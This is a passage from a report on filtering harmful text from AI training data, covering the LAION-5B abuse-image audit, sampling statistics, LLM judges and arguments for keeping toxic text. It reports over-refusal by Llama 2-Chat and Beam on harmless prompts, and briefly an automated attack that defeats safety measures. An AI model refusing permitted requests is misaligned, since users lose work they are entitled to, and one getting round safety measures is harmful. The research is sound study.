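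A much smaller group can also choose sources by hand. The research group EleutherAI assembled the Pile in 2020 from 22 components, including medical papers, court documents, patents, film subtitles and the proceedings of the European Parliament. Filtered pages from Common Crawl supplied only about 28 per cent of the text. Laurençon and colleagues single out the Pile for its documentation, because its makers analysed topics, pejorative language and social bias in the text, and recorded what they knew about licences and authors' consent.

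Choosing sources by hand did not prevent every problem. One of the largest components, Books3, contained copyrighted books from a piracy site, and a Danish anti-piracy group had it taken offline in 2023.

In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, an 8-terabyte collection of works whose licences permit AI training. They could not fully automate the work because people had to verify and annotate the material. The resulting models performed about as well as Llama 2, which Meta had released two years earlier. The Common Pile is evidence that a selected corpus can produce a useful model, but its makers selected texts they had permission to use. A text with an open licence can still be hateful or false, and old public-domain books often carry the prejudices of their time.

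### The audit of LAION-5B

Much of the case for outside checking comes from LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.8 billion links to images with their captions. LAION, a German nonprofit, built it from Common Crawl, and developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. LAION had applied filters for child sexual abuse material before releasing the dataset.

A tip from the researcher Alex Champandard led to the audit. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, he came across an entry whose Spanish caption seemed to describe child exploitation and alerted David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory. In Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel recalls that the work began around September 2023 and was "a bit slow and methodical".

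The auditors could not look through a sample themselves. They did not view any abuse images, IT World Canada reported, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) combined four methods. Cryptographic hashes find exact copies of known images, and PhotoDNA also finds slightly altered ones. The third method finds similar images by comparing lists of numbers that represent their content, and the fourth uses trained classifiers. Thiel found many hundreds of known abuse images and new candidates that outside organisations verified.

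LAION took the dataset offline as soon as it learned of the findings. Thiel attributed the problem to competition, telling Fortune (2023) that many generative AI projects had been "effectively rushed to market".

LAION (2024) released a cleaned version eight months later. It compared the dataset with more than 16 million hashes, most of them from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, and removed 2,236 links. These included the 1,008 that Stanford had reported, and many of the others were probably dead. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but that holds only for material these organisations already knew about, because their lists don't include images that nobody has reported.

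LAION concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough and advised other developers to use lists of hashes of images that experts have identified as harmful. Human checking scales well this way, because experts identify an image once and every developer can then remove copies without seeing it. The lists do little against subtle harm in text, because a hash matches only copies and a writer can express the same contempt in new words.

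As a further precaution, LAION removed about 65 million pairs that had both a very high "unsafe" score and suspicious keywords, or around 29,000 pairs for each known link. When harm is very rare, a filter may have to discard a lot of harmless material to remove it.

### China's rule on spot checks

China has written human checking into its guidance for AI companies. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee SAC/TC260, covers companies that offer generative AI to the public. They assess their systems against it when they register a service with the authorities. It contains two tests of training data that involve sampling:

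- **Each source.** The company samples a source before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use the source.
- **The whole corpus.** People check at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96 per cent must pass. Keyword lists and classifiers check at least another tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98 per cent.

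A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), repeats the figures. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. The manual check now covers 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images. But the 4,000-item sample and the 96 per cent pass mark are in an appendix of reference methods, while the 5 per cent limit is in the main text. Companies may also test a source with keywords or classifiers instead of people.

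A catalogue lists the standard, formally numbered *GB/T 45654-2025*, as recommended. CSET, the American research centre that translated it, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter measures, given the intense competition among Chinese AI companies.

An item in the 4,000-item check fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks, 29 of which also count as "illegal and unhealthy" in the test of sources. Developers elsewhere would recognize many of these risks, such as obscenity, ethnic hatred, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The list also includes incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image. A checker who applied it strictly might reject an accurate article about official misconduct as well as a racist one.

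### What 4,000 items can show

If *p* is the share of items that pass and *n* is the number checked, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* at 0.96 and *n* at 4,000, the margin is 0.6 percentage points either way. The formula does not include the size of the corpus, so a random sample of 4,000 documents gives as accurate an estimate for Marin's 18.7 billion documents as it would for a million.

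The pass mark therefore separates corpora quite well. A corpus with 97 per cent acceptable items would almost always pass, while one with 95 per cent would pass about twice in a thousand attempts. These figures assume that checkers judge every item correctly, but people often disagree about which text is harmful. A corpus that passes can also still contain a lot of harmful text. If 4 per cent of Marin's documents were unacceptable, that would be about 750 million documents.

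The sample is much less informative about rare harms. If a kind of harm makes up a share *q* of the corpus, the chance of finding no case of it in a sample of *n* pages is (1 − *q*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *q* is about 3/*n*, or 0.075 per cent for a sample of 4,000. A sample of that size could therefore contain no case even if 14 million pages in a corpus of 18.7 billion were harmful.

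| True share of the harm | Cases expected in 4,000 | Chance of finding none | Pages in 18.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | Almost zero | 187 million |
| 0.1% | 4 | 2% | 18.7 million |
| 0.01% | 0.4 | 67% | 1.9 million |
| 0.001% | 0.04 | 96% | 187,000 |

The rate in LAION-5B is far lower than any in this table. With 1,008 links among 5.8 billion, a sample of 4,000 would contain 0.0007 cases on average. An auditor would need to check about 17 million random images for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

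People can clean a corpus by reading a sample of pages from each website and rejecting the bad sites, which also removes pages that nobody has read. Otherwise, sampling only measures what a corpus contains. Reading 100 pages from each of the 614 sites in ROOTS would take one person about a year. Doing the same for a million sites would take about 1,600 person-years, which is a lot of work but far less than the 300,000 person-years needed to read all of Marin's documents.

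Decisions about whole sources are crude, however. With a limit of 5 per cent hateful posts, curators would accept every post from a forum at 4 per cent and reject even the good posts from a forum at 6 per cent. They cannot reliably tell these two forums apart from a sample of 100 pages, because the margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

### Scale and the curators' taste

BigScience's nominated sources supplied about a third less text than suited its computing budget. It added the crawl to make up the shortfall and to keep BLOOM comparable with other models, despite misgivings about privacy and consent. Even with the crawl, ROOTS comes to very roughly 350 billion tokens, about a fiftieth of what Marin plans to use. Some languages also had little text to choose from. The African languages in the Niger-Congo and Mande families together supplied about 0.4 gigabytes.

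People can curate data at web scale if they choose whole datasets. Marin's developers did this, but others had already filtered most of the text, so the developers' choice governs licences and origins more than content. Human selection also doesn't clearly produce a more capable model. Models trained on RefinedWeb's filtered crawl slightly outperformed those trained on the Pile, whose sources people selected, on general questions.

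Kreutzer and colleagues suggest documenting a corpus when nobody can clean it fully. They cite *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, for this approach. The corpus's makers would publish a quality score for each language and describe any known faults. This lets the next developer decide whether to use the text, though it does not remove any harm.

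The other common objection is that curators impose their own taste. Jo and Gebru accept that selective collecting gives archivists a lot of power and that political pressure can influence what they collect. Professional editing doesn't guarantee balance either, since newspapers have political leanings and choose topics for their readers. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that ROOTS over-represents privileged voices because it relies on medium and large digital sources. ROOTS also reflects who took part and what they could find. Its websites include 108 in Spanish but only two each in Hindi, Yoruba and Simplified Chinese.

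Jo and Gebru's answer is to have several people review each decision and keep records, which spreads the power more widely than when one engineer compiles a dataset alone. Automatic filters also depend on people's taste. Reddit users' votes helped shape GPT-3's quality classifier, and those users never had to explain their votes. If a developer publishes a written collection policy, people whose writing a curator has left out can at least dispute it.

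## The case for language models as judges, with people checking them

A large language model can also follow a written policy and apply it to far more pages than any group of curators could. An LLM judge is a model that takes a set of guidelines and a page and returns a label, such as "toxic". The guidelines can explain in plain English how a page that sells opioids differs from a thread where people compare how they quit opioids, and a capable model can use the whole page to tell the two apart. If the labels are wrong, the developer can rewrite a paragraph of the guidelines and run the judge again.

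The most capable models cost too much to run on billions of pages, so developers usually have one of them, called the teacher, label a sample. They then train a much smaller model, the student, to reproduce those labels and run it on the rest of the corpus. People write the guidelines, label a set of test pages and check the results. Supporters see this as a way to apply a few experts' judgment to a whole corpus, even for harms without a large collection of labelled examples.

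### Labelling whole web pages

Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft built a filter of this kind. Their scheme covers five harms: hate and violence, ideological harm (which includes misinformation, conspiracy theories and bias), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. A page gets a separate label of safe, topical or toxic for each harm. A study of suicide might be topical for self-inflicted harm and safe for the other four.

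A few hundred random test pages would have included only a handful of toxic ones, so the team started with a million random pages from Common Crawl. They used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, with a deliberately broad prompt to pick out anything remotely related to the five harms. This left about 50,000 pages, from which they drew pages on a range of topics before adding some unrelated ones. Two experts, each with more than five years' experience of assessing such content, labelled the resulting 491 pages. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

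The team then wrote a stricter prompt for GPT-4o, with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, and revised it over several rounds. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) and is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The prompt separated toxic pages from all others with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79, for an F1 of 0.83. Perspective's F1 on the same pages was 0.63, even though the team split each page into short pieces and used the highest score. Its precision was nearly as good, at 0.80, but it missed about half of the toxic pages. Jigsaw built Perspective mainly to detect abuse, so the tool was likely to miss a fraud guide or a false cure written in polite language.

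Mendu and colleagues then used the prompt to label 3 million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a large open corpus of filtered web pages. They trained a student model called HarmFormer on 258,000 of these, leaving out most of the safe pages because they would have far outnumbered the rest. HarmFormer has 149 million parameters, very few for a language model, and five outputs, one for each harm.

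| Harm | Toxic share of Common Crawl | Toxic share of C4 | Toxic share of FineWeb | Prompt's F1 against the experts | HarmFormer's F1 against the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
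| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Any harm | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The filtered datasets C4 and FineWeb have much less toxic sexual content than Common Crawl, but toxic hate and ideological harm are slightly more common in them. This may be partly because quality filters remove many shopping pages, which raises the share of everything else. Removing those pages also raises the share of topical pages, from 3.4 per cent in Common Crawl to 6.8 per cent in C4 and 10.6 per cent in FineWeb. A filter that removed both toxic and topical pages from FineWeb would discard nearly three topical pages for every toxic one.

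Both models had trouble with news reports that quote hateful statements without endorsing them. These reports account for most of HarmFormer's false alarms. Mendu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the prompt used to label HarmFormer's training data, because it mislabels such pages too.

### How far to trust the scores

In the last two columns of the table, the prompt's F1 shows how well it matched the experts, while HarmFormer's shows how well it matched the prompt. For hate and violence, the prompt caught 61 per cent of the pages that the experts labelled toxic, and HarmFormer caught 44 per cent of the pages that the prompt labelled toxic. If their errors are unrelated, HarmFormer would catch only about 27 per cent of the pages that experts would label toxic, plus any it flagged that the prompt had missed.

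One other test did not depend on the prompt's labels. It used 1,680 short texts that OpenAI had published with labels for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. The prompt had an F1 of 0.80, HarmFormer 0.73 and Perspective 0.66. HarmFormer's lead over Perspective was much smaller than one would expect from its score of 0.85.

A cleaner design does not use the judge to label the test set. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification*, a 2026 report on a small filter for chatbot prompts, describes a benchmark that no teacher model labelled. The developers used it to choose among candidate teachers, and the best had an average F1 of only 0.52 across categories.

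The expert-labelled pages have a different weakness, because GPT-4o had already selected most of them. Harmful pages that it missed could not enter the test, so the prompt's true recall may be lower than 0.79. Mendu and colleagues tested their broad prompt on about 200 pages, and it flagged them all, but they had found these pages by typing the topics into search engines, which tends to turn up obvious examples. The broad prompt flagged about 5 per cent of its million pages, while the stricter one later labelled as many as 7.5 per cent of a million Common Crawl pages as topical or toxic, which suggests that the broad prompt missed some.

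It is also hard to say how many of the flagged pages in Common Crawl are really toxic. On the expert-labelled set, the prompt wrongly flagged roughly 6 per cent of the non-toxic pages, assuming that few pages fall under two harms. Its error rate must be lower across Common Crawl, where it flagged only 4.1 per cent of all pages, presumably because ordinary pages are easier to judge than ones chosen for their difficult subjects. We can't tell how much lower it is without a random sample that people have labelled.

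The prompt also worked badly on other models. Its F1 score fell to 0.64 with Google's Gemini 2 Flash and to 0.35 with the open model Gemma 2. A small version of DeepSeek's R1 missed 97 per cent of the toxic pages and scored 0.06. Mendu and colleagues had expected the other models to do worse than GPT-4o, because they had tuned the wording to GPT-4o. A developer who moves to a new model therefore has to test the prompt again, and perhaps rewrite it.

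The team worked only with English and did not train a language model on the filtered text. They tested six existing models on 10,376 openings taken from the labelled pages, each cut at the point most likely to draw out something harmful. Judged with the prompt, 27 per cent of the results were toxic, rising to 76 per cent after openings that were already toxic. All six models had been trained on unfiltered or lightly filtered text, so the test cannot show how filtering with HarmFormer would have changed their output.

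### Newer judges

In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) compared 14 models newer than GPT-4o, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 56 news comments labeled by crowd workers. Each model estimated the probability that a comment was toxic. The chance that a model gave a toxic comment a higher score than a non-toxic one ranged from 0.84 to 0.905. With so few comments, many of the differences between models may be luck.

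Simpler tools did well on this kind of text. Yadav trained a statistical model that only counts words and pairs of words, using the crowd's labels for 142,658 comments from the same source. On comments held out of training, it also scored about 0.905, although the two sets of comments are not directly comparable. Perspective scored 0.95 on a smaller set, but it had probably been trained on the same comments, which would give it an advantage. A large model may add little if a developer already has a great many human labels for the right kind of text, but it can be used without any.

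Safety models built to screen chatbot conversations did much worse. Llama Guard 3 and two similar models scored between 0.57 and 0.72, where guessing would get 0.5. They are designed to catch clear policy violations, but many of the comments were borderline.

Some judges flag too much and others too little. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge matched 86.4 per cent of the human labels on text that language models had written. It called 748 harmless texts hateful and missed 270 hateful ones. GPT-5.4-mini erred the other way in *Safety-Flag* (2026), leaving nearly a fifth of harmful content unflagged. Older open models can be far more one-sided. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that Mistral labelled 60 per cent of non-hateful tweets as hate speech, while Zephyr failed to flag 73 per cent of offensive language. A single accuracy figure can hide the direction of a judge's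 errors, which matters a great deal when most pages in a corpus are harmless. At Mistral's error rate, a filter would discard more than half of the good text.

### The cost of a million pages

Yadav also audited a commercial model, under the pseudonym System One, that returns probabilities instead of text. Having it answer ten yes-or-no questions about each comment cost $25 per million comments. It scored 0.83 on the 56 comments, and only the best of the 14 larger models was clearly better.

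Web pages are longer than comments. At the same price per token, judging documents of about 1,350 tokens, the average in Marin's corpus, would cost roughly $80 per million documents, or $1.5 million for all 18.7 billion. The larger models cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much, so running one on the whole corpus would cost at least $15 million. A leading company may be able to afford that, but it is a lot to spend on a filter that developers will want to revise and run again.

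Student models bring the cost down further. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, describe a student with 4 billion parameters that labels 18 properties of a document, including safety on a five-step scale. They wrote about 8,000 words of guidelines and had several leading models apply them to a sample. Some of the commercial services rejected harmful documents, so people had to label those by hand. The student takes 10.3 hours to label a million documents on one high-end graphics processor (GPU), which would cost about $20 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

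Idahl and colleagues have released labels for more than 3 billion documents. In one run, they used 3,936 GPUs to label about 500 million documents in three and a half hours. At that pace, labeling Marin's entire corpus would take five or six days.

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a report on a corpus of 23.6 billion web pages, explains why its student model labels pages so much faster than the teacher. The teacher, which has 32 billion parameters, could process 1.4 pages a second on each GPU, and the student could process 70. Switching to a model with half a billion parameters made the work only 3.6 times faster. Cutting the average answer from 791 tokens to 51 made it another ten times faster, and training the student to work without the written instructions made it 1.4 times faster again. Labelling the whole corpus took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or just under four per million pages.

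These labels cover subject and quality, not harm, but the results illustrate a risk for harm filters. The student's agreement with two reference models averaged 0.71, close to the teacher's 0.74, but for spotting errors in text extraction, agreement fell from 0.74 to 0.27. A student that labels several harms could also do well on average and fail badly on one of them, as HarmFormer's results for hate and violence suggest.

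*Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection* (Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) provides the best evidence that student models can learn to recognise hate. Dang and colleagues had four open models act as judges and label 240,647 texts, mostly from forums and other discussions. They used the results to train a student model with 1 billion parameters, then tested it on sixteen collections of text that people had labelled. The student's F1 was 0.55 when trained on human labels alone, 0.63 when trained on the judges' labels, and 0.65 when trained on both. The gain from 0.55 to 0.63 still depended on people, because Dang and colleagues used human labels to learn how much weight to give each judge. When they gave each judge an equal vote, the student's F1 was only 0.57.

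### Mistakes that judges share

Much of this work uses language models to grade other language models. Idahl and colleagues scored their student against Gemini 3 Pro, and Essential-Web used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as references. If the student, the teacher and the reference all make the same mistake, the test counts it as correct. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their evaluation.

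Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found a mistake of this kind in all seven models they tested, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models tend to treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Haiku labelled the reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

The main test used 1.25 million news comments with crowd labels. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12 per cent of those without a "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51 per cent of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the share rose from 6 to 10 per cent. To check that the words themselves were responsible, Yue and Vance changed "you" to "they" in harmless replies deep in a thread, which cut the share that Haiku flagged from 28 to 20 per cent. Changing "they" to "you" in other comments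 raised the share.

Showing Haiku the comment that someone was replying to did not solve the problem. This weakens the argument that judges do better because they can use context. It also suggests that judges may struggle with pages like the opioid thread, where people advise each other and constantly say "you".

Ordinary agreement scores can miss such a bias. On one sample, Haiku's ratings matched the crowd's labels better than the open model Gemma 3's did. But Haiku's ratings made comments seem to get more toxic deeper in a thread, because people say "you" more often there. The crowd's labels and Gemma's ratings both showed comments getting slightly less toxic.

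Polling several models, a common remedy, only helps if they make different mistakes. In a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For nearly every question, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often outvoted. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A panel of judges may therefore become less useful as a check as models improve.

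### Choosing what people check

People can catch shared mistakes, but they can label only a tiny part of a corpus, so it matters which part they see. In active learning, a developer trains a classifier on a few human labels, uses it to find examples it is likely to get wrong, has people label those, and retrains it.

OpenAI used this method in 2022 to filter the training images for its image generator DALL·E 2. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how staff began with written definitions of violent and sexual images and a few hundred examples for and against each category. The training set held hundreds of millions of images. To choose more of them for labelling, OpenAI used two techniques:

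- To reduce false alarms, it set the classifier's threshold so low that almost every harmful image was flagged, along with many harmless ones. People then labelled the flagged images, most of which were harmless, and the classifier learnt from the corrections.
- To find harmful images that the classifier missed, it trained hundreds of versions, each on a different part of the labelled data. This revealed which known harmful images a version tended to miss when it had not seen them in training. A program then searched the unlabelled images for similar ones, and people labelled those.

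The second technique addresses the weakness in Mendu and colleagues' test set because it searches for harm among the images the classifier would have passed. But it has to start from a harmful image someone has already found, so it is unlikely to reveal a kind of harm nobody has thought of.

The final filter removed about 5 per cent of the images, most of which did not break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI accepted this because adding knowledge to a trained model is easier than removing it. A model trained on the filtered images produced less explicit content but was more biased. When asked for "a ceo", it generated almost only men, whereas a model trained on the unfiltered images had generated some women. The filter had made the word "woman" 14 per cent less frequent in captions and "man" 6 per cent less frequent. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often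 than men, and that the classifier might be biased.

To correct this, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose half of a dataset shows cats and half shows dogs, and a filter removes 50 per cent of the cats and 75 per cent of the dogs. Twice as many cats as dogs remain, so counting each dog twice restores the balance. OpenAI did not have to name the affected groups in advance. It trained a second classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used the two probabilities to set the weight:

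weight = *P*(unfiltered | image) / *P*(filtered | image)

An image with an 80 per cent chance of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1 per cent of their original values. But reweighting cannot bring back images the filter removed. If few images of some group survive, the model trains on the same few more often. OpenAI did not regard the problem as solved, and its later *DALL·E 3 System Card* again mentions biases that a filtering classifier may have learnt.

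The same approach can save money with LLM judges. *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (2025) describes a system in which small models label the easy texts and call a large model only for hard ones. On toxicity tasks, this cut calls to the large model by more than 70 per cent. People could take the large model's place, or form a third level above it.

Such a system needs to recognise hard cases, and a model's confidence is not always a good guide. In Yadav's full set of comments, System One's confidence had almost no relation to how much people disagreed. When it gave a 97 per cent probability that a comment was toxic, only about half of the human raters thought so. Yadav was better able to find comments that divided people by asking narrower questions, such as whether a comment contained a threat or an insult, and looking for comments with several borderline answers. But the original confidence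 score was better for finding the decisions most likely to have bad consequences.

Labels from active learning cannot show how often a filter errs across a corpus, because the examples are deliberately unusual. For that, people need to label a random sample, which can also correct the judge's overall figures. In the simplest version,

estimated harmful share = *J* + (*h* − *j*)

where *J* is the share of the whole corpus that the judge flags, and *h* and *j* are the shares of the sample that people and the judge flag. If the judge flags 4.1 per cent of the corpus and 4.2 per cent of the sample, while people flag 3 per cent of the sample, the estimate is 2.9 per cent. On average, this gives the figure that people would have reached by labelling everything, however biased the judge is.

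Yue and Vance developed a more efficient version that samples some comments more often than others and accounts for the uneven sampling in the calculation. In simulations, a thousand human labels were enough to reject Haiku's false finding that toxicity rises deeper in a thread. But the correction applies only to totals and trends, so a filter that uses Haiku's labels would still remove the same harmless replies.

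## The case for leaving harmful text in the training data

Some researchers and developers would leave much of the harmful text in the training data. They argue that a model has to read hateful text to learn to recognise it, that filters also remove text by people who have done nothing wrong, and that developers can correct a model's behaviour in post-training.

An LLM judge can tell a page that sells opioids from a thread about quitting them partly because its training data included both kinds of text. If developers removed every sales page from their corpora, later models would learn less about the euphemisms sellers use and would probably make worse judges. Similarly, a chatbot can't decline to agree with a coded insult unless it recognises the insult.

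Mistakes are also easier to fix in post-training. If a rule about swearing turns out to be too strict, a developer can rewrite it and tune the model again, whereas a mistake in a pretraining filter lasts until the developer trains a new model. OpenAI, by contrast, filtered DALL·E 2's training images so strictly on the grounds that knowledge is easier to add later than to remove.

### Meta's reasons for limited filtering

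Meta made this case in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of open-weight models. Meta excluded certain sites known to contain a lot of personal information but did no other filtering, though others may already have filtered some of the datasets it used. It wanted the models to be "more widely usable across tasks", such as classifying hate speech, and to avoid "accidental demographic erasure", meaning the loss of text by or about particular groups. It also expected the chat version to need fewer safety-tuning examples, and warned developers not to deploy the models without such tuning.

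Meta reported that less heavily filtered models needed fewer safety examples, but gave no figures. Before any safety tuning, Llama 2 was about as toxic as its competitors, and Meta speculated that its own light filtering might explain why it was no better. On ToxiGen, a set of texts about minority groups, between 21 and 26 per cent of Llama 2's continuations were toxic. The figure was 14.5 per cent for the smallest Falcon model, which was trained on RefinedWeb, but 23.4 per cent for a larger Falcon model, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

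Meta also estimated that only about 0.2 per cent of its English documents were likely to be toxic. A classifier scored each line, and Meta averaged the scores within each document. One hateful line among a hundred harmless ones barely changes the average, so the estimate is probably too low.

When Meta safety-tuned its models by adding up to about 100,000 safety examples to roughly 900,000 examples of helpful answers, their safety scores rose sharply and their average helpfulness stayed the same. However, according to *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), the three sizes of Llama 2-Chat refused 19, 17 and 35 per cent of a set of non-toxic prompts, and answered a further 3, 3 and 9 per cent with a refusal that was itself harmful. Responses also varied between demographic groups, so a developer who avoids filtering to protect those groups may still fail them during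 safety tuning.

These models are now old, but Reflection AI's Beam also fails to answer nearly a fifth of harmless requests.

### Filtering the same corpus more and less strictly

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test of the drawbacks of filtering. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, quality, toxicity or sources of the text. For the toxicity experiments, they scored documents with Perspective and removed those above a threshold.

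They then measured each model's toxic output by giving it prompts that tend to draw out abuse and having Perspective score what it wrote next. To measure how well each model recognized toxicity, they trained it further on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, then had it label new examples. The table shows the results for C4 without its usual word filter, as percentage changes from the model trained on all the text.

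| Pages removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxic text | Answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Scores below 0.06 (the least toxic pages) | 92% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

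Filtering out pages that scored above 0.5 cut toxic output by about a third, but reduced the ability to recognise toxic text by less than 2 per cent. Recognition fell steeply only under the strictest filter, and mostly on examples that people had written to fool classifiers. The score on the hardest set of these dropped from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on ToxiGen, which contains a lot of implicit hate, dropped only from 91.1 to 90.2.

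These results don't support the strong claim that a model must be pretrained on a great deal of hateful text to recognise it later. The labelled examples seem to have made up for most of what the filters removed. The results may matter less to someone who wants a model to follow written guidelines without further training, as LLM judges do, because Longpre and colleagues did not test that. Every model was also pretrained on some hateful text, because Perspective misses so much of it.

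The last row of the table is better evidence for leaving toxic text in. Removing the least toxic pages improved both toxicity recognition and general question answering, even though the model had less text to learn from. The benefit may come from other traits of toxic documents rather than the abuse itself. In C4, the documents that Perspective rated as highly toxic were about two and a half times as long as average. In the Pile, books had the most toxic and sexual content of any source but also scored high on quality, so a toxicity filter can remove novels along with hateful text.

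C4's word list was an inefficient way to reduce toxic output. It removed 21 per cent of the text and cut toxic output by 26 per cent, while the 0.7 threshold achieved nearly the same reduction by removing 14 per cent.

The researchers used Perspective both to choose which pages to remove and to grade the models' output, so contempt that it can't detect would have passed through the filter and gone uncounted. They had the resources for only one run of each experiment, which makes differences of a per cent or so uncertain. They also did not remove an equal amount of random text for comparison, and acknowledged that the losses in question answering might come from having less data. They recommended that developers give priority during pretraining to a model's ability to recognise toxicity and curb toxic output afterwards, but did not test this by putting their models through safety training.

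### Adding 4chan to a filtered corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme abuse. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 per cent in five-point steps. They kept the amount of C4 the same so that adding 4chan posts did not reduce the amount of ordinary text, and they trained each version twice.

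Their explanation for why toxic text might help starts with how a model stores concepts. As it reads, a model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which works like an arrow in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in that space. Because there are more concepts than dimensions, directions overlap, and pushing the model away from one concept also disturbs others. For a concept *i*, Li and colleagues define this "entanglement" as its largest overlap with any other concept *j*:

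entanglement of *i* = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, for all *j* ≠ *i*

Each *v* is an arrow of length 1 pointing in its concept's direction. The value is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

In one experiment, a tiny model was trained to store 12 patterns in four dimensions, where some overlap is unavoidable. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. As they became more common, their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8. By analogy, if a corpus contains little hate, the model may store toxicity in a direction that it also uses for unrelated concepts. Suppressing toxicity would then damage its other abilities.

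Results from the larger models modestly supported this idea. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations identified toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, when 25 per cent of the training data came from 4chan than when none did. The gain was concentrated in certain components, which matters because a developer can choose to intervene only on those.

The researchers tried steering, which shifts the numbers in selected components away from the toxic direction while the model writes. They also tried a written instruction to be respectful, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The table shows toxicity scores on ToxiGen prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

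| Correction applied | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it before any correction, but less toxic after each type of correction. The gains from weak steering and DPO were large, with almost no increase in loss, while the gain from supervised fine-tuning was tiny. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity but raised the loss substantially, to 3.23. At that loss, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 25 equally likely tokens, compared with 14 at a loss of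 2.62. Steering worked best with 10 per cent 4chan text, and larger shares made the steered models more toxic again.

The experiment does not show what happens when a developer leaves a crawl alone. Li and colleagues treated C4 as clean, but Mendu and colleagues found that about 2 per cent of its pages were toxic. Li and colleagues therefore compared models trained on some toxic text with models trained on much more, nearly all of it from one openly abusive forum. A model might learn a clear direction for that kind of abuse but only a vague one for polite contempt. The largest training run used 25.7 billion tokens, about a seven-hundredth of what Marin plans to use, and a bigger model might need far fewer examples to separate toxicity well.

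The paper's test of deliberate attacks is also inconclusive. It used an automated method to find prompts that defeat safety measures, and tried it on 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46 per cent of requests against the model trained without 4chan text and 38.5 per cent against the model trained with it. With so few requests, that gap could easily be chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time against both models.

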